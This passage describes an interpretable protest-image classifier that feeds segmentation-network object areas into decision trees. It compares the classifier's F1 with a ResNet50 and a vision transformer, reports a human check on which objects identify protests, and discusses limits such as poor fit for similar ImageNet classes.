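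The best version reached an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.75 for a ResNet50 and 0.82 for a vision transformer trained on the same images. Some of the gap is probably because the vocabulary has no entry for fire or police officers. With a vocabulary of only 80 object types, F1 rarely exceeded 0.5. Scholz and colleagues also asked a person which objects identified 1,000 of the protest images as protests. The segmentation network had given the same name to 68% of those objects, or 74% when related names such as "child" and "person" counted as a match.

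The explanation is faithful to the decision trees by design, since they receive only the object areas. It does not explain why the segmentation network labelled something a flag. The approach suits scenes that contain different objects better than it suits ImageNet's similar classes. A kit fox and a red fox have the same parts, so a list of parts and their areas would leave out most of the differences in colour and shape between them.
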